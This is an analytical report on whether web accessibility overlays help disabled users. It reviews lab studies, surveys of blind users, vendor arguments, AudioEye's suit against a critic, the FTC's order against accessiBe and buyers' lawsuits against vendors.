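The vendor AudioEye reports in *AI for Accessibility and Scale* (2026) that its automation uses about 140 rules to cover 37 of WCAG's Level A and AA criteria (version 2.2 has 55) and resolves about 50% of the issues it detects. If it detected 57% of all issues, the share that Deque found for axe-core, it would repair about 29% of them (0.57 × 0.50). That would be a useful start for many websites. AudioEye sells human testing and custom repairs for the rest, and accepts that automation alone cannot find or fix many of the barriers that affect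 disabled users most.

Overlays do not always improve automated results either. In *Overlays Underwhelm at ID24*, the accessibility specialist Roselli (2022) ran axe on a page before and after switching on accessiBe's overlay, and reported violations rose from 4 to 12. The test covered only one page and an old version of the product. A buyer who ran the same check would have seen that something was wrong, whereas buyers of the overlays in the Drexel study would have seen an improvement.

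The Drexel study has a clear advantage over an audit of live websites because the researchers planted the errors. They knew what the overlays had to repair, and they could compare the same pages with and without an overlay. But as with the Government Digital Service's test page, the result depends on which errors the testers planted, and we can't estimate from two small websites what proportion of barriers a typical overlay removes from a typical shop's website. The study does show that a website can do better on an automated check, and even be reported as fully compliant, while still having severe errors.

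Some of the new alt text and field labels may well have helped visitors. The study does not rule this out, because it counted errors instead of asking disabled people to complete a purchase.

### Kubesch's festival website and its 21 visitors

Kubesch included disabled people in her study. She first tested the festival website against WCAG 2.1 and found 26 violations at Levels A and AA. She then repeated the test with each overlay running, leaving the settings menu closed so that she measured only the automatic repairs. The overlays made the site meet two success criteria it had failed, but one overlay's heavy use of ARIA made the site fail two others. Depending on the overlay, 24 or 26 violations remained.

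The figures add up only if each violation is a failed criterion, and WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at those two levels. Counting this way gives no credit for partial repairs. An overlay that correctly described 30 of 40 images would have improved the site, but the site would still fail the criterion for text alternatives. The count is therefore good evidence that the overlays did not make the site conform to WCAG, but weaker evidence about how much easier or harder the site became to use.

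The 21 participants in the user study all had permanent visual impairments. Some could read text printed over a photograph on the site only after an overlay put a black background behind the words. An overlay also changed a link that a screen reader had announced as "Link, Download" to "Link, This Link Opens An Image Download", which some participants found clearer and others found tediously long.

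Kubesch grouped the usability ratings by how far people had got with the overlay:

1. They never noticed it.
2. They noticed it.
3. They interacted with it.
4. They activated it.

People who never noticed an overlay gave the best ratings, and the ratings fell at each further step. The average was between "okay" and "good", below the range the questionnaire's scale treats as acceptable. The thesis, quoted in the Spanish blog post *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* (2024), calls usability and user experience "marginal at best".

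The falling ratings are mainly evidence about the menu. They are little evidence of whether the automatic repairs helped, because even participants who noticed nothing received those repairs. The ratings also don't prove that overlays make websites worse. Nobody assigned participants to the four levels, so people who were already struggling with the site may have been the most likely to look for help and open the menu. Their low ratings would then partly reflect the site. With 21 participants spread over four levels, a few unhappy people could also shift an average a long way.

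The observations of problems with the menus are more convincing because they do not depend on averages. Kubesch reports that 36% of participants, or seven or eight people, noticed none of the overlays. On one overlay, screen reader users first got an English invitation to a special mode, although the website and the overlay were in German. A participant with low vision saw a button with a stick figure but did not know what it was for. Others got stuck on the profiles, and one asked, "What if multiple apply to me?" Another said they would have to be very interested in the website to work through all the options.

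Even so, many participants liked the idea. Asked how they wanted to browse in future, they answered:

| Preference | Participants |
|---|---|
| Own settings and assistive technology only | 11 |
| Own settings and assistive technology, plus an overlay | 6 |
| An overlay only | 1 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| No comment | 2 |

The person who wanted to rely on overlays alone never noticed one during the study. Kubesch suspects that volunteers for accessibility research tend to favor a proposed innovation, and that people who meet barriers on most websites will welcome anything that promises access. Some reasons for interest in overlays were practical, though. One participant could imagine using an overlay on a hotel's computer, which would lack their own settings, but expected to fail because the menus were not intuitive enough.

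Conffab's *The Impact of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2025) reports that Kubesch also interviewed two accessibility consultants and two representatives of overlay companies. She concludes that nobody should use overlays in their current form, though she leaves open that automated tools could become useful if disabled people help to design them. Her recommendation rests on her data and on the principle that a product should not improve some people's experience at the expense of others'. A site owner who rejected that principle would still have to weigh the visitors who could finally read the text over the photograph against the screen reader users who landed in the cookie banner while looking for press releases.

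### Overlays on US state government websites

The third project looked at overlays that governments had installed. In 2025 the accessibility specialists Alison Walden and Matt Vitale checked US state government websites against accessibility standards and tried them with screen readers and other assistive technology. They describe the results in *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (2026), a guest article for the Law Office of Lainey Feingold. Many sites had basic accessibility features, but their menus often did not work properly with a keyboard or a screen reader. Form fields had missing or wrong labels, and some important information was available only in inaccessible PDFs.

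Some of the states were using overlays, so Walden and Vitale tried features such as larger text and stronger contrast. The features did not solve the existing problems, and some made content harder to read or broke parts of the website. Walden illustrated the article with a cartoon of a person who has turned on the accessibility feature and finds that the buttons don't work. This can happen, for instance, when enlarged text spills out of a fixed-size box and covers the button below, so that a click lands on the text.

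A broken button on a government website can be worse than one on a shop's, because a resident who needs to renew a licence cannot go to another state to do it. The states had also chosen the sites and overlays themselves, so the study avoids an objection to the Drexel and festival tests, in which researchers chose both. The faults it found were the ones that residents would meet.

Live websites make it harder to tell what an overlay contributed, however. Barriers on a site with an overlay show that it did not remove all of them, but it may have removed others before the researchers tested the site. State governments are also unusual customers, with legal duties and often their own accessibility staff. A chart of 2022 data reproduced by Conffab shows that accessibility apps become more common further down the popularity ranking of websites, peaking at 1.3% of desktop pages. The typical buyer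 is probably more like the florist in Delaware than a state government, and a small shop may have nobody to notice when a feature breaks the checkout.

When Walden and Vitale checked again a year later, fewer states were using overlays. Several things could explain the decline. The FTC had announced its settlement with accessiBe in January 2025, and state and local governments were preparing to meet new technical standards by an April 2027 deadline. Some state offices had also come to oppose the products. Illinois's Office of Information Accessibility, for example, advises against overlays on state websites, though it says they may eventually become effective.

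Disappointing results may also have played a part, but a cancelled subscription does not show how the site's users were affected. Residents gained if a state removed the overlay and repaired its own code. If it only removed the overlay, they may have been spared some broken buttons but lost any correct labels the script had added to forms.

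## What do disabled users and practitioners say about overlays, and how do vendors reply?

Most blind and low-vision people who have answered surveys about overlays consider them ineffective or harmful, and so do most accessibility practitioners. But the two user surveys are small, and both recruited participants through organisations that had already criticised overlays. Vendors reply that automation is quick and affordable, and that their human experts can deal with what it misses.

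### What 47 blind and low-vision people reported

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays*, surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and then interviewed 12 of them. The researchers recruited participants through groups such as the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), a large US membership organisation, and avoided recruiting on social media. Respondents had most often come across accessiBe's overlay (55%), followed by AudioEye's (45%) and UserWay's (36%).

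Thirty-four people had used an overlay's features and rated how effective they were:

| Rating | People |
|---|---|
| Very effective | 3 |
| Somewhat effective | 7 |
| Not very effective | 8 |
| Not at all effective | 16 |

That makes 24 negative ratings out of 34 (71%), while ten people found the features at least somewhat effective.

According to the summary on UW CREATE's site, 42% of respondents stopped using websites with overlays. This is the study's best-known figure, but it represents 20 people and seems to include some who only visited less often. The group's most common reason was that the site had become less accessible.

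The researchers also found that people visited sites significantly less often after an overlay appeared (p = .028). This fall is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Given the reported test statistic of 1.9, the p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a decrease. A test for a change in either direction would give about .057, just above the usual threshold of .05. The reported effect size of 0.6 also implies that the calculation used only about ten people's answers, since (1.9 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 10.

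Respondents reported these problems most often on sites with overlays:

| Problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrong reading or focus order | 64% |
| Missing or wrong labels on form fields | 62% |
| Overlay's screen reader conflicts with the user's own | 51% |
| Missing or broken links | 49% |
| No keyboard access | 49% |

The site's own code could cause any of these problems except the conflict between screen readers, which must come from the overlay. Laboratory tests found that overlays were fairly good at labelling form fields, so many of the bad labels may have been on the site already and the overlay failed to repair them, but a visitor can't tell whether that is what happened.

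Interviewees explained that overlays can conflict with a visitor's own screen reader. Some overlays have a "screen reader mode" that reads the page aloud, so a blind visitor, who normally arrives with a screen reader already running, may hear two voices at once. The overlay can also take over the visitor's shortcut keys, so that pressing H, for example, no longer jumps to the next heading.

Interviewees were particularly frustrated when this happened on sites they had to use, such as those of utility companies. A customer can leave an online shop and buy elsewhere, but someone with only one electricity supplier can't abandon its website, so the 42% figure may miss some of the people whom overlays affect most.

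Some participants did benefit from larger text or different colour contrast, as did several people with low vision in Kubesch's study. A few also saw the appeal of a product that could update many websites at once. But participants understood that vendors were selling to someone else. "The disabled person is absolutely not the customer," one told Makati and colleagues, adding that vendors were selling fear of lawsuits. Several had come to treat an overlay as a sign that the site underneath was probably inaccessible.

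### How far the surveys can be trusted

The 47 respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the 42% figure would run from about 30% to 57%. The NFB had condemned overlay vendors' marketing three years earlier, so its members may have started with a poor opinion of the products. People who have had a bad experience with overlays are also more likely to answer a survey about them. The interviewees knew more about technology than most web users.

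Surveys are also biased because people tend to notice an overlay's interruptions but not its repairs. A blind shopper who hears "Card number" at the checkout has no reason to suspect that an overlay supplied the label, but will certainly notice a second voice. More than a third of Kubesch's participants noticed none of the overlays on her test site.

Houle asked about harm directly in a second survey, reported in *Study Reveals*, which drew 42 responses through the newsletter of the American Council of the Blind, another US membership organisation. Thirty respondents were fully blind and 12 partially blind. Eighteen called overlays very harmful, 12 called them moderately harmful, 11 chose "no impact or mixed effects", and one found them very helpful. Houle runs a web design agency that sells accessible websites, and ends the article by advising readers to remove their overlays and consider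 the agency's services.

The two surveys are weak evidence of how many blind people overlays harm, but they are better evidence of how the harm happens, because a few credible accounts are enough to establish that an overlay can talk over a screen reader. Kubesch's observations and the organisations' statements describe similar conflicts.

### What disability organisations asked for

The National Federation of the Blind (2021) passed two resolutions on overlays at its July convention. One, on the technology in general, is more moderate than many later accounts suggest. It accepted that overlays "may help to make certain parts of a website nonvisually accessible" and welcomed any solution that gives blind people real access, but it objected to vendors' promises of full compliance and protection from lawsuits.

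The resolution gave examples of errors an overlay could make. An overlay might describe a photograph as two people in front of a building when the useful description was "Sarah and George standing in front of Macy's department store". It could also misread the layout of a table or mark ordinary text as a heading. Image models have improved greatly since 2021, but a model still needs information identifying Sarah and George to name them in a description.

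Members also described a practical nuisance. A site would prompt them to press Alt+1 or some other combination to start a screen reader mode, but they could not find out whose overlay it was, whether it was on or how to turn it off. The NFB therefore demanded that overlays let users:

- know that an overlay is available
- tell whether it is running
- turn it on or off
- adjust it with accessible controls
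- contact the vendor

A vendor could meet all five demands and still sell overlays. An off switch would also deal with much of the conflict that interviewees described to Makati and colleagues, provided it stopped the automatic repairs as well as the menu.

The other resolution condemned accessiBe specifically. The National Federation of the Blind's board had already cancelled the company's sponsorship of the convention. In its *National Convention Sponsorship Statement Regarding accessiBe* (2021), the board accused accessiBe of scornfully dismissing blind people's concerns and treating blind experts disrespectfully in private meetings. These complaints are about the company's conduct, not how well its product worked.

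The American Council of the Blind (2021) also welcomed innovation but opposed any response that creates a separate experience for people who use assistive technology. It wanted blind and low-vision users to give meaningful feedback on products meant for them.

The European Disability Forum and the International Association of Accessibility Professionals (IAAP) said in their *Joint Statement on Accessibility Overlays* (2023) that overlays do not make a website accessible or compliant with European law, and are no substitute for fixing the site. They also raised a privacy problem. Some overlays detect that a visitor is using assistive technology, which can reveal a disability, and the visitor may have no way to opt out. IAAP had a reason to go easy on vendors, since the overlay vendor AudioEye was one of its members.

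### The practitioners' case

WebAIM's *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results* (2021) asked people who work on web accessibility to rate the effectiveness of "overlays, plugins, or widgets that automate accessibility changes". Of the 676 who answered, 37% called them not at all effective, 32% not very effective, 28% somewhat effective and 3% very effective. WebAIM did not control the sample, and the question covered a wide range of products, all of which predate the current generation of AI.

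Among practitioners with disabilities, 72% gave one of the two negative ratings. OZeWAI, an Australian accessibility group, presents this figure as the view of "individuals with impairments", but these respondents work in accessibility and know more about overlays than most disabled web users do.

The critics' best-known document is the Overlay Fact Sheet, an open statement maintained by Groves. It traces overlays from text-to-speech products of the late 1990s, through menus for changing fonts and colours, to products that try to repair a site's code. Its signatories accept that automation can repair a fair number of problems, but say that an overlay cannot achieve full compliance. The tests of overlays on real and purpose-built sites support both points.

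When Groves wrote about the list, more than 230 people had signed it, including disabled people and contributors to web standards. The number had grown to nearly 600 by the time Roselli (2021) wrote *#UserWay Will Get You Sued*. The signatures show how widely specialists share the view, but they add no new test results. Groves also saw the list as protection, because vendors might bully a single critic but could hardly pursue hundreds who said the same thing.

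Roselli has documented many individual overlay failures. These include the page where accessiBe's overlay tripled the number of errors that axe reported, an overlay that itself broke WCAG's contrast rules, and a page that broke when the visitor declined the overlay. On an article in *The Stanford Daily*, UserWay's dark mode did not work. The plug-in that apparently replaced it worked with a mouse, but keyboard users could not reach it. Roselli picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often overlays fail. But anyone could check them at the time, which isn't true of most vendors' success rates.

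Many of the critics have something to sell. Groves worked for Level Access, which competes with AudioEye, and Roselli is a consultant. When the NFB passed its resolutions, Wieland (2021) publicised them for Allyant, a seller of accessibility services, in an article that also explained how to get started with WCAG compliance. A year after the NFB turned away accessiBe's money, eSSENTIAL Accessibility, which has since merged with Level Access, sponsored the NFB's convention (Level Access, 2022).

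These interests are a good reason to discount the critics' general claims about the market, but they matter less where people with no product to sell have reached the same conclusion. Several universities, which are potential buyers of overlays, advise against them. Carleton University's web team lost interest after a 2021 online conference where speaker after speaker warned against overlays, many from their own experience as disabled web users. The University of Michigan's *Use of Overlays* also discourages them, but the university's staff plan to keep testing the products as AI improves.

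### The vendors' replies

The fullest defence is AudioEye's *Amended Complaint* (2023), from its defamation suit against Roselli. The complaint was written to win a case, but it sets out the arguments in detail.

AudioEye argues that manual work alone cannot keep up with the size of the internet and how fast it changes. The company counts 1.9 billion websites, with 250,000 more appearing every day. It estimates that making half of them accessible by hand would take 83.5 billion hours, or a year's work for 40 million people.

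That works out to about 88 hours per website, or a little over two working weeks. The total sounds impossible because it adds up the work of nearly a billion separate owners, each of whom has to do only their own share. Developers can also repair a template once for all the sites that use it. AudioEye is right that an overlay starts work much sooner than a developer could. But it concedes that automation "can only address the issues that a program is able to detect", so a shop may still have its worst barriers the day after it installs an overlay. AudioEye also gives customers an "Accessibility Score" that updates in real time, but if the score is based on automated tests, it would miss the same barriers.

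AudioEye says automation can "quickly and inexpensively address the most commonly occurring accessibility issues". The North Bay Business Journal's *For blind internet users, business website accessibility fixes can be worse* found vendors charging about $50 to $1,000 a month. If a developer charges $100 an hour, AudioEye's 88 hours would cost $8,800, enough for almost 15 years of a $50-a-month overlay but less than nine months of a $1,000 one. For a florist with a small site, the saving is real. But the comparison holds only if the overlay does the same job as the developer, and the tests suggest that it leaves serious barriers in place.

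AudioEye replies that traditional consultants, the expensive option, often fail too. It audited 55 websites that had used them and found significant barriers on 41 (75%) and some issue on all 55. This is a fair warning that hiring a consultant may not be enough. But AudioEye chose the sites and did the audit itself, and it reports no equivalent figure for its own customers. It also says that many companies never hire programmers to carry out the consultants' advice, so some of the 41 sites may have barriers because their owners didn't act on the advice.

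AudioEye says that people who insist on repairing every site by hand "ultimately impede accessibility", because most sites will go on waiting for repairs. On this view, an online shop with labelled form fields and a broken menu is better than one where neither works. The NFB and the Fact Sheet's signatories both accept that overlays can fix some things, so the disagreement is mainly about side effects.

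The argument is strongest for an overlay that adds missing labels and doesn't otherwise interfere. It is much weaker for one that talks over the visitor's screen reader, because that visitor may have managed better without it. The argument also assumes that the site's owner would otherwise have done nothing. If an owner cancels a planned repair because of the overlay, visitors may lose more than they gain. *From Struggle to Success* cites earlier research that makes this criticism, and the University of Michigan also worries that overlays divert time and money from repairs. Neither source measures how often this happens.

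AudioEye's main complaint is that critics dismiss automation as useless and wrongly say that the company sells nothing else. Specialists, including testers with disabilities, carry out its audits and custom repairs. The company agrees that its toolbar, a menu of display settings, does not make a site accessible on its own. In *Overlays and Accessibility*, AudioEye acknowledges that overlay tools "often fail to address the root issues", especially when vendors market them as complete solutions. Elsewhere it says that purely automated approaches "just don't work effectively", and both statements are consistent with Roselli's criticism.

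Human experts should help a great deal, because they can name Sarah and George, or notice that a date picker traps the keyboard and write code to release it. But if a script delivers their repairs, those repairs are no more permanent than the automatic ones. Expert work is also optional, since the complaint describes AudioEye offering manual work when problems remain "and a client requests additional service". A site can therefore use AudioEye's script without any expert having looked at the site.

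There is almost no independent evidence on these hybrid services. Kubesch and the Drexel researchers tested automatic repairs and menus. Makati and colleagues' ratings cover overlays as a group, and respondents were unlikely to know which sites had paid for the extra work. A fair test would have disabled people attempt the same tasks on three versions of each site: one with automation alone, one with custom repairs added, and one with the site's own code fixed.

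### AudioEye's lawsuit against Roselli

In March 2022, Roselli told J.D. Power, a research firm and AudioEye customer, on Twitter that AudioEye's product "does not work". The next month, AudioEye sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Roselli (2023) discusses in *#AudioEye Will Get You Sued*. AudioEye sued Roselli in New York in March 2023. Its amended complaint asked the court to order him to remove earlier "disparaging statements" and make no new ones, as Roselli (2023) recounts in *#AudioEye Is Suing Me*.

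In its complaint, AudioEye also attacked the Overlay Fact Sheet and misquoted it. The company claimed that Groves had accused newer overlays of "preventing assistive technology from being used easily". In the sheet, the phrase refers to faults in a website's own code, which newer overlays are meant to fix.

In July 2023 Roselli's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case under New York's law against SLAPPs, which are lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. The parties settled before the court ruled. Roselli (2024) published their joint statement in *#AudioEye Has Dropped Its Suit Against Me*. AudioEye accepted that Roselli's remarks were opinion, agreed to give at least $10,000 to the NFB, and dropped the case in a way that bars it from suing over the same statements again. Roselli acknowledged having experience only with AudioEye's toolbar and never having been a customer with access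 to its other services.

The settlement did not resolve whether AudioEye's repairs work. Roselli's criticism of the company is somewhat weaker because it was not based on a test of those repairs. The concession does not affect Roselli's tests of accessiBe and UserWay.

The suit also discouraged some people from describing their experiences. A student writing a master's thesis on overlays reported that a participant who had read about the case phoned in a panic and asked not to be identified in the thesis. According to Roselli, the French vendor FACIL'iti had also sued critics; it had been in litigation with the accessibility specialist Julie Moynat since 2021 and had won a case against Koena. Surveys that recruit through blind people's organisations probably attract too many critics of overlays, but fear of a lawsuit may have kept some critics from taking part.

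## Have courts and regulators accepted overlays as compliance?

AudioEye's suit against Roselli was about what a critic may say, but other cases have dealt more directly with whether overlays do what vendors promise. Judges have refused to treat a vendor's clean report as proof that a website is accessible, though most of the cases ended in settlements. The FTC has restricted what one vendor may claim in its advertising, but its order does not ban overlays.

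### What the law asks of a website

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, and Title III covers businesses that serve the public. In April 2024 the US Department of Justice published a rule under Title II that makes WCAG 2.1 Level AA the technical standard for governments' websites and mobile apps (UserWay, *Legal Intelligence Report*, 2024). Satish M reports in *European Accessibility Act 2026* (2026) that the department has since moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The first, for larger governments, is in April 2027.

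Businesses have no equivalent rule. In a Title III case, the court decides whether disabled customers have full and equal access, and WCAG is evidence on that question, not the legal test. Judges also disagree about which websites the ADA covers. Bloomberg Law's *Blind Woman's Accessibility Suit Against Website Can Proceed* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a New York federal judge held that the ADA covers commercial websites, in a suit by a blind woman who had tried several times to buy something from Vanilla Chip. Some other federal courts require the website to have a connection with a physical shop.

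A state government can therefore at least measure its website against a fixed list of criteria. The law sets no such list for businesses, so no checker can confirm a vendor's promise of "ADA compliance" to a florist.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to many consumer products and services sold in the European Union, including online shops. Enforcement so far has been through court cases, warning letters and checks by market authorities, and Satish M found no published fines as of late November 2026. The statement by the European Disability Forum and IAAP that overlays do not satisfy European law is an informed opinion, not a ruling.

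### Clean reports in court

In 2021 the retailer U.S. Wings asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a suit claiming that blind people could not use its website. It had bought a year's service from accessiBe, which had sent it three audit reports and concluded in each that the site complied with WCAG 2.1. The judge let the case continue because the plaintiff still alleged several barriers and U.S. Wings had not shown that it had "undoubtedly fixed" the site. A few months earlier the same court had refused a similar request from Grace Products, another accessiBe customer.

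Each company argued that the case against it was moot. Under Title III, a private plaintiff can win an order to repair the site but not damages, so a company that has already removed the barriers can argue that the court has nothing left to order. To succeed, the company must make it "absolutely clear" that the site complies and will continue to comply. That is a heavy burden for any defendant, and neither ruling established that the overlay had failed. But the rulings mean that a passing result from the vendor may not end a case when the plaintiff disputes it. A company that relies on an overlay probably also has more trouble proving that compliance will last, since the repairs disappear when the subscription ends.

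Another New York judge accepted the argument and dismissed a suit over a sunglasses website that allegedly had missing alt text, unannounced pop-ups and functions that needed a mouse. Mondaq's *Lawsuit dismissed as moot based on unrebutted evidence that website is accessible* explains that the company had worked on the site and the plaintiff did not rebut its evidence. In the Grace Products case, by contrast, the plaintiff had filed a supporting affidavit. Such rulings depend on what each side submits, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a blind customer can buy from the site.

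Two settlements from late 2021 went further than the rulings. In one, Murphy, a screen reader user, had sued Eyebobs, an online eyewear retailer whose site ran accessiBe's overlay. Groves filed a detailed declaration explaining why the case should proceed despite the overlay. Eyebobs settled and agreed to an accessibility programme covering its website, any new websites and its mobile apps, which overlay vendors do not claim to repair.

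The human resources company ADP was using AudioEye's overlay when blind employees sued it. In their settlement, the two sides agreed that overlays like those from AudioEye and accessiBe "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility". The wording is unusually clear, but it binds only ADP, and parties to a settlement can define accessibility however they like.

### What the FTC alleged against accessiBe

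accessiBe began selling accessWidget in 2019. It advertised that the product could make any website comply with WCAG within 48 hours and would keep it compliant by rescanning it every 24 hours. The most popular plan, for websites with fewer than 1,000 pages, cost $490 a year.

The FTC told accessiBe in November 2022 that it was investigating the company. Its eventual complaint had three counts. The first was that accessiBe's claims about its product were false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. The other two were that the company had disguised advertisements as independent articles and had failed to disclose its connections with the people who published them.

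For the first count, the FTC relied on manual tests of websites in industries from banking to restaurants. Besides the useless alt text, the complaint describes faults such as these on sites with accessWidget installed:

| Part of the website | What the user encountered |
|---|---|
| Reservation form | The keyboard could not move from one month to another |
| Shopping cart | The screen reader said nothing when an item went into the cart |
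| Restaurant menu | The screen reader announced the dessert tab as selected while the page showed appetizers |
| Five-star rating | The screen reader called it a "previous" button |
| Property search | The price slider did not work by keyboard |
| E-book shop | The code hid pictures of featured books from screen readers |

Many of these faults appear only when someone interacts with the page, so a rule-based checker could easily miss them. The FTC did not estimate how common they were, alleging only that they occurred "in a number of instances", and this leaves open how the same sites would have performed without the overlay. However, it also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they examined, which would be hard to explain as a few isolated cases.

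Unless a business paid for additional services, accessWidget did not repair PDFs, audio, video or several other kinds of content. It also did not work on other companies' domains, where many small businesses take bookings or payments. A blind shopper might therefore choose a product on a page the overlay had repaired, then get stuck at a checkout it did not cover. The FTC alleged that accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in its terms of service, blog posts and minor pages of its website.

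Besides the $1,900 article on Webdesigner Depot, accessiBe paid $850 for a disguised review on another design site, uxplanet.org, and hired a marketing company to produce many more. The marketing company also tried to push users' criticism further down Google's search results. In some cases accessiBe asked publishers to leave out any sign that an article was sponsored. It did not begin checking the articles until April 2023, and many were still online without a proper disclosure when the FTC filed its complaint. A shop owner searching for independent opinions could easily have read accessiBe's advertising and never reached blind users' complaints.

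### What the order forbids and requires

The commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, the FTC announced in April 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires accessiBe to:

- pay $1 million, which the FTC can use for refunds
- have reliable evidence before claiming that an automated product can make any website comply with WCAG, keep it compliant or deliver other benefits
- stop misrepresenting its products' cost, limits and performance
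- stop presenting paid reviews as independent, and disclose its connections with reviewers
- tell customers before they pay that the product will not repair other companies' domains or subdomains that don't use it
- report on its compliance and keep records, including any tests that contradict its claims

The order normally lasts 20 years and binds accessiBe, not other vendors. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

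Under the order's rule on evidence, qualified people must have carried out the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. In its complaint, the FTC cited W3C and the university institute behind WAVE for the view that no automated tool can determine by itself whether a website meets accessibility standards. A perfect score from WAVE or accessScan would therefore probably not be enough to support an advertisement that promises compliance, although the order names neither tool.

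accessiBe can still sell accessWidget if it describes the product truthfully. The order sets no minimum for how well the overlay must work, and nobody has to repair the websites in the complaint. The refunds are for buyers, not for the blind customers who could not use their websites.

The refunds are also likely to be small. accessiBe's home page once advertised 167,743 customers, and $1 million split equally among that many would be about $6 each. The settlement is about 2% of the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million. Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, called it "a pittance" compared with that revenue and argued that other vendors could regard such a sum as a cost of doing business. His criticism of the payment is fair, but the limits on advertising could cost accessiBe more, because automatic compliance was its main selling point.

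UsableNet, an accessibility company that tracks lawsuits, urged the FTC to consider the wider harm to buyers and disabled people. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2025) said the order "provides comprehensive relief overall" and left it unchanged.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Commissioner Holyoak, supports the case but takes no position on whether the ADA or WCAG makes a website's owner responsible for the accessibility of other companies' domains. An inaccessible payment page can stop a customer from paying regardless of who is responsible for it, but the answer could decide who has to repair it.

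accessiBe remains in business. In July 2026, accessiBe (2026) published six reports on how AI-generated content is affecting accessibility at US companies, and warned that online shops had checked almost none of theirs.

The FTC had already used similar reasoning against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". One of its services supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the service was ineffective, and in September 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle this and other allegations. Unlike an overlay, the service only claimed to find violations. A false pass could leave a business worse off than no check, because the owner would have less reason to ask a lawyer.

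### Buyers who sued their vendors

When a blind person sued the online florist BloomsyBox in December 2023, the company expected help from UserWay, which had advertised "legal mitigation with a $1 million guarantee" on its website. According to BloomsyBox's complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, UserWay replied that the monthly plan did not include legal support. BloomsyBox bought an annual plan, and within hours UserWay sent it a "Legal Action Guide" with general information about the ADA. Four days after BloomsyBox received the lawsuit, UserWay told the florist that its support case was closed.

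BloomsyBox hired a lawyer and paid to settle. In July 2024 it sued UserWay on behalf of itself and other customers. UserWay asked the court to dismiss the case, and in February 2026 a magistrate judge, who assists the district judge, made these recommendations:

| Claim | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer fraud under Delaware law | Proceed | BloomsyBox identified specific promises and the losses they caused |
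| Negligent misrepresentation | Proceed | It was too early to decide whether a rule against suing for purely financial losses applied |
| Breach of contract | Dismiss | BloomsyBox itself argued that UserWay's terms were not binding |
| Breach of federal warranty law | Dismiss | A class action needs at least 100 named plaintiffs, and there was only one |
| Order against UserWay's conduct | Dismiss | BloomsyBox now knows about the alleged deception and is unlikely to buy again |

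None of these reasons depends on whether the overlay worked. At this stage the magistrate had to assume BloomsyBox's account was true, and UserWay can still contest it. BloomsyBox could also try to refile the dismissed claims.

UserWay pointed out that BloomsyBox had told the New York court in the earlier case that its website met accessibility standards. The magistrate rejected this argument because BloomsyBox had settled that case before any court accepted the statement. But any shop that buys an overlay may face the same conflict. It has good reason to say its site is accessible when a blind customer sues it, and equally good reason to say the opposite when it sues the vendor, so neither statement is a substitute for testing the site.

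A district judge must decide whether to adopt the recommendations. The Law Office of Lainey Feingold thought the judge would probably adopt them and that the two sides would then begin exchanging evidence. The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinions* (2026) lists no ruling in the case between late August and 10 November 2026.

Tribeca Skin Center, a New York dermatology practice, brought a similar case against accessiBe. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2024) includes a claim for breach of contract. Another buyer, Urbani Truffles, was sued by a customer and brought accessiBe into the case as a third party, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). The docket also records a consent decree, a settlement approved by the court, in February 2025.

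If BloomsyBox wins, its blind customers may benefit only indirectly. The florist wants to recover the price of the subscriptions, the costs of the earlier lawsuit and the cost of properly repairing its website. Only the repair money would make it easier for blind customers to order flowers, and only if the florist spends it on repairs.

### Do overlays attract lawsuits?

Many businesses that use overlays have been sued over accessibility. *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (Feingold, 2025) cites UsableNet's count of more than 1,000 such businesses in 2024 and 119 in May 2025 alone. The more precise figures usually attributed to UsableNet are 1,023 cases in 2024 (25% of its total) and 456 in the first half of 2025 (22.6%), though secondary accounts often give the wrong year for them.

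The totals behind such percentages vary widely. UsableNet's 25% implies about 4,100 suits in 2024, but Accessibility.com's *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) counts 1,202. For 2025, *ADA Website Accessibility* (Corbeels, 2026) gives 3,117 federal suits, while an AudioEye analysis cited by Satish M gives 26,253. These projects can't all be counting the same kind of case, so dividing one project's overlay cases by another's total would produce a misleading percentage. UsableNet and AudioEye also sell services to businesses that fear being sued.

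The figures are enough to refute any promise that an overlay makes a business immune from lawsuits. They cannot establish that overlays make a lawsuit more likely, because that depends on how many similar businesses use them. Suppose there are 100,000 online shops, and that customers sue 4,000 of them in a year, including 1,000 with overlays:

| Shops with overlays | Share of them sued | Share of other shops sued |
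|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 25,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 5% |

In all three cases, 25% of the sued shops have an overlay. But compared with shops without one, shops with an overlay are three times as likely to be sued in the first row, equally likely in the second and half as likely in the third.

The 2022 data that Conffab reproduced doesn't reliably fill the gap, because it covers websites of every kind, while plaintiffs concentrate on shops. Accessibility apps never appeared on more than 1.3% of desktop pages in that data, which would make a site with an overlay about 25 times as likely to face a suit. But retailers were the target of 47% of the complaints examined for the *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report*, and sellers of consumer goods were the target of another 22%. If shops are also more likely than other sites to buy overlays, much of the apparent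 risk comes from being a shop.

A lawsuit may also be the reason a site has an overlay. In 2024, 48% of the filings that Accessibility.com counted were against companies that had been sued before. A company might install an overlay because of its first lawsuit and still have it when the second arrives, so the company would appear in the statistics as a sued site with an overlay. A fair study would compare similar shops and record when each one installed its overlay.

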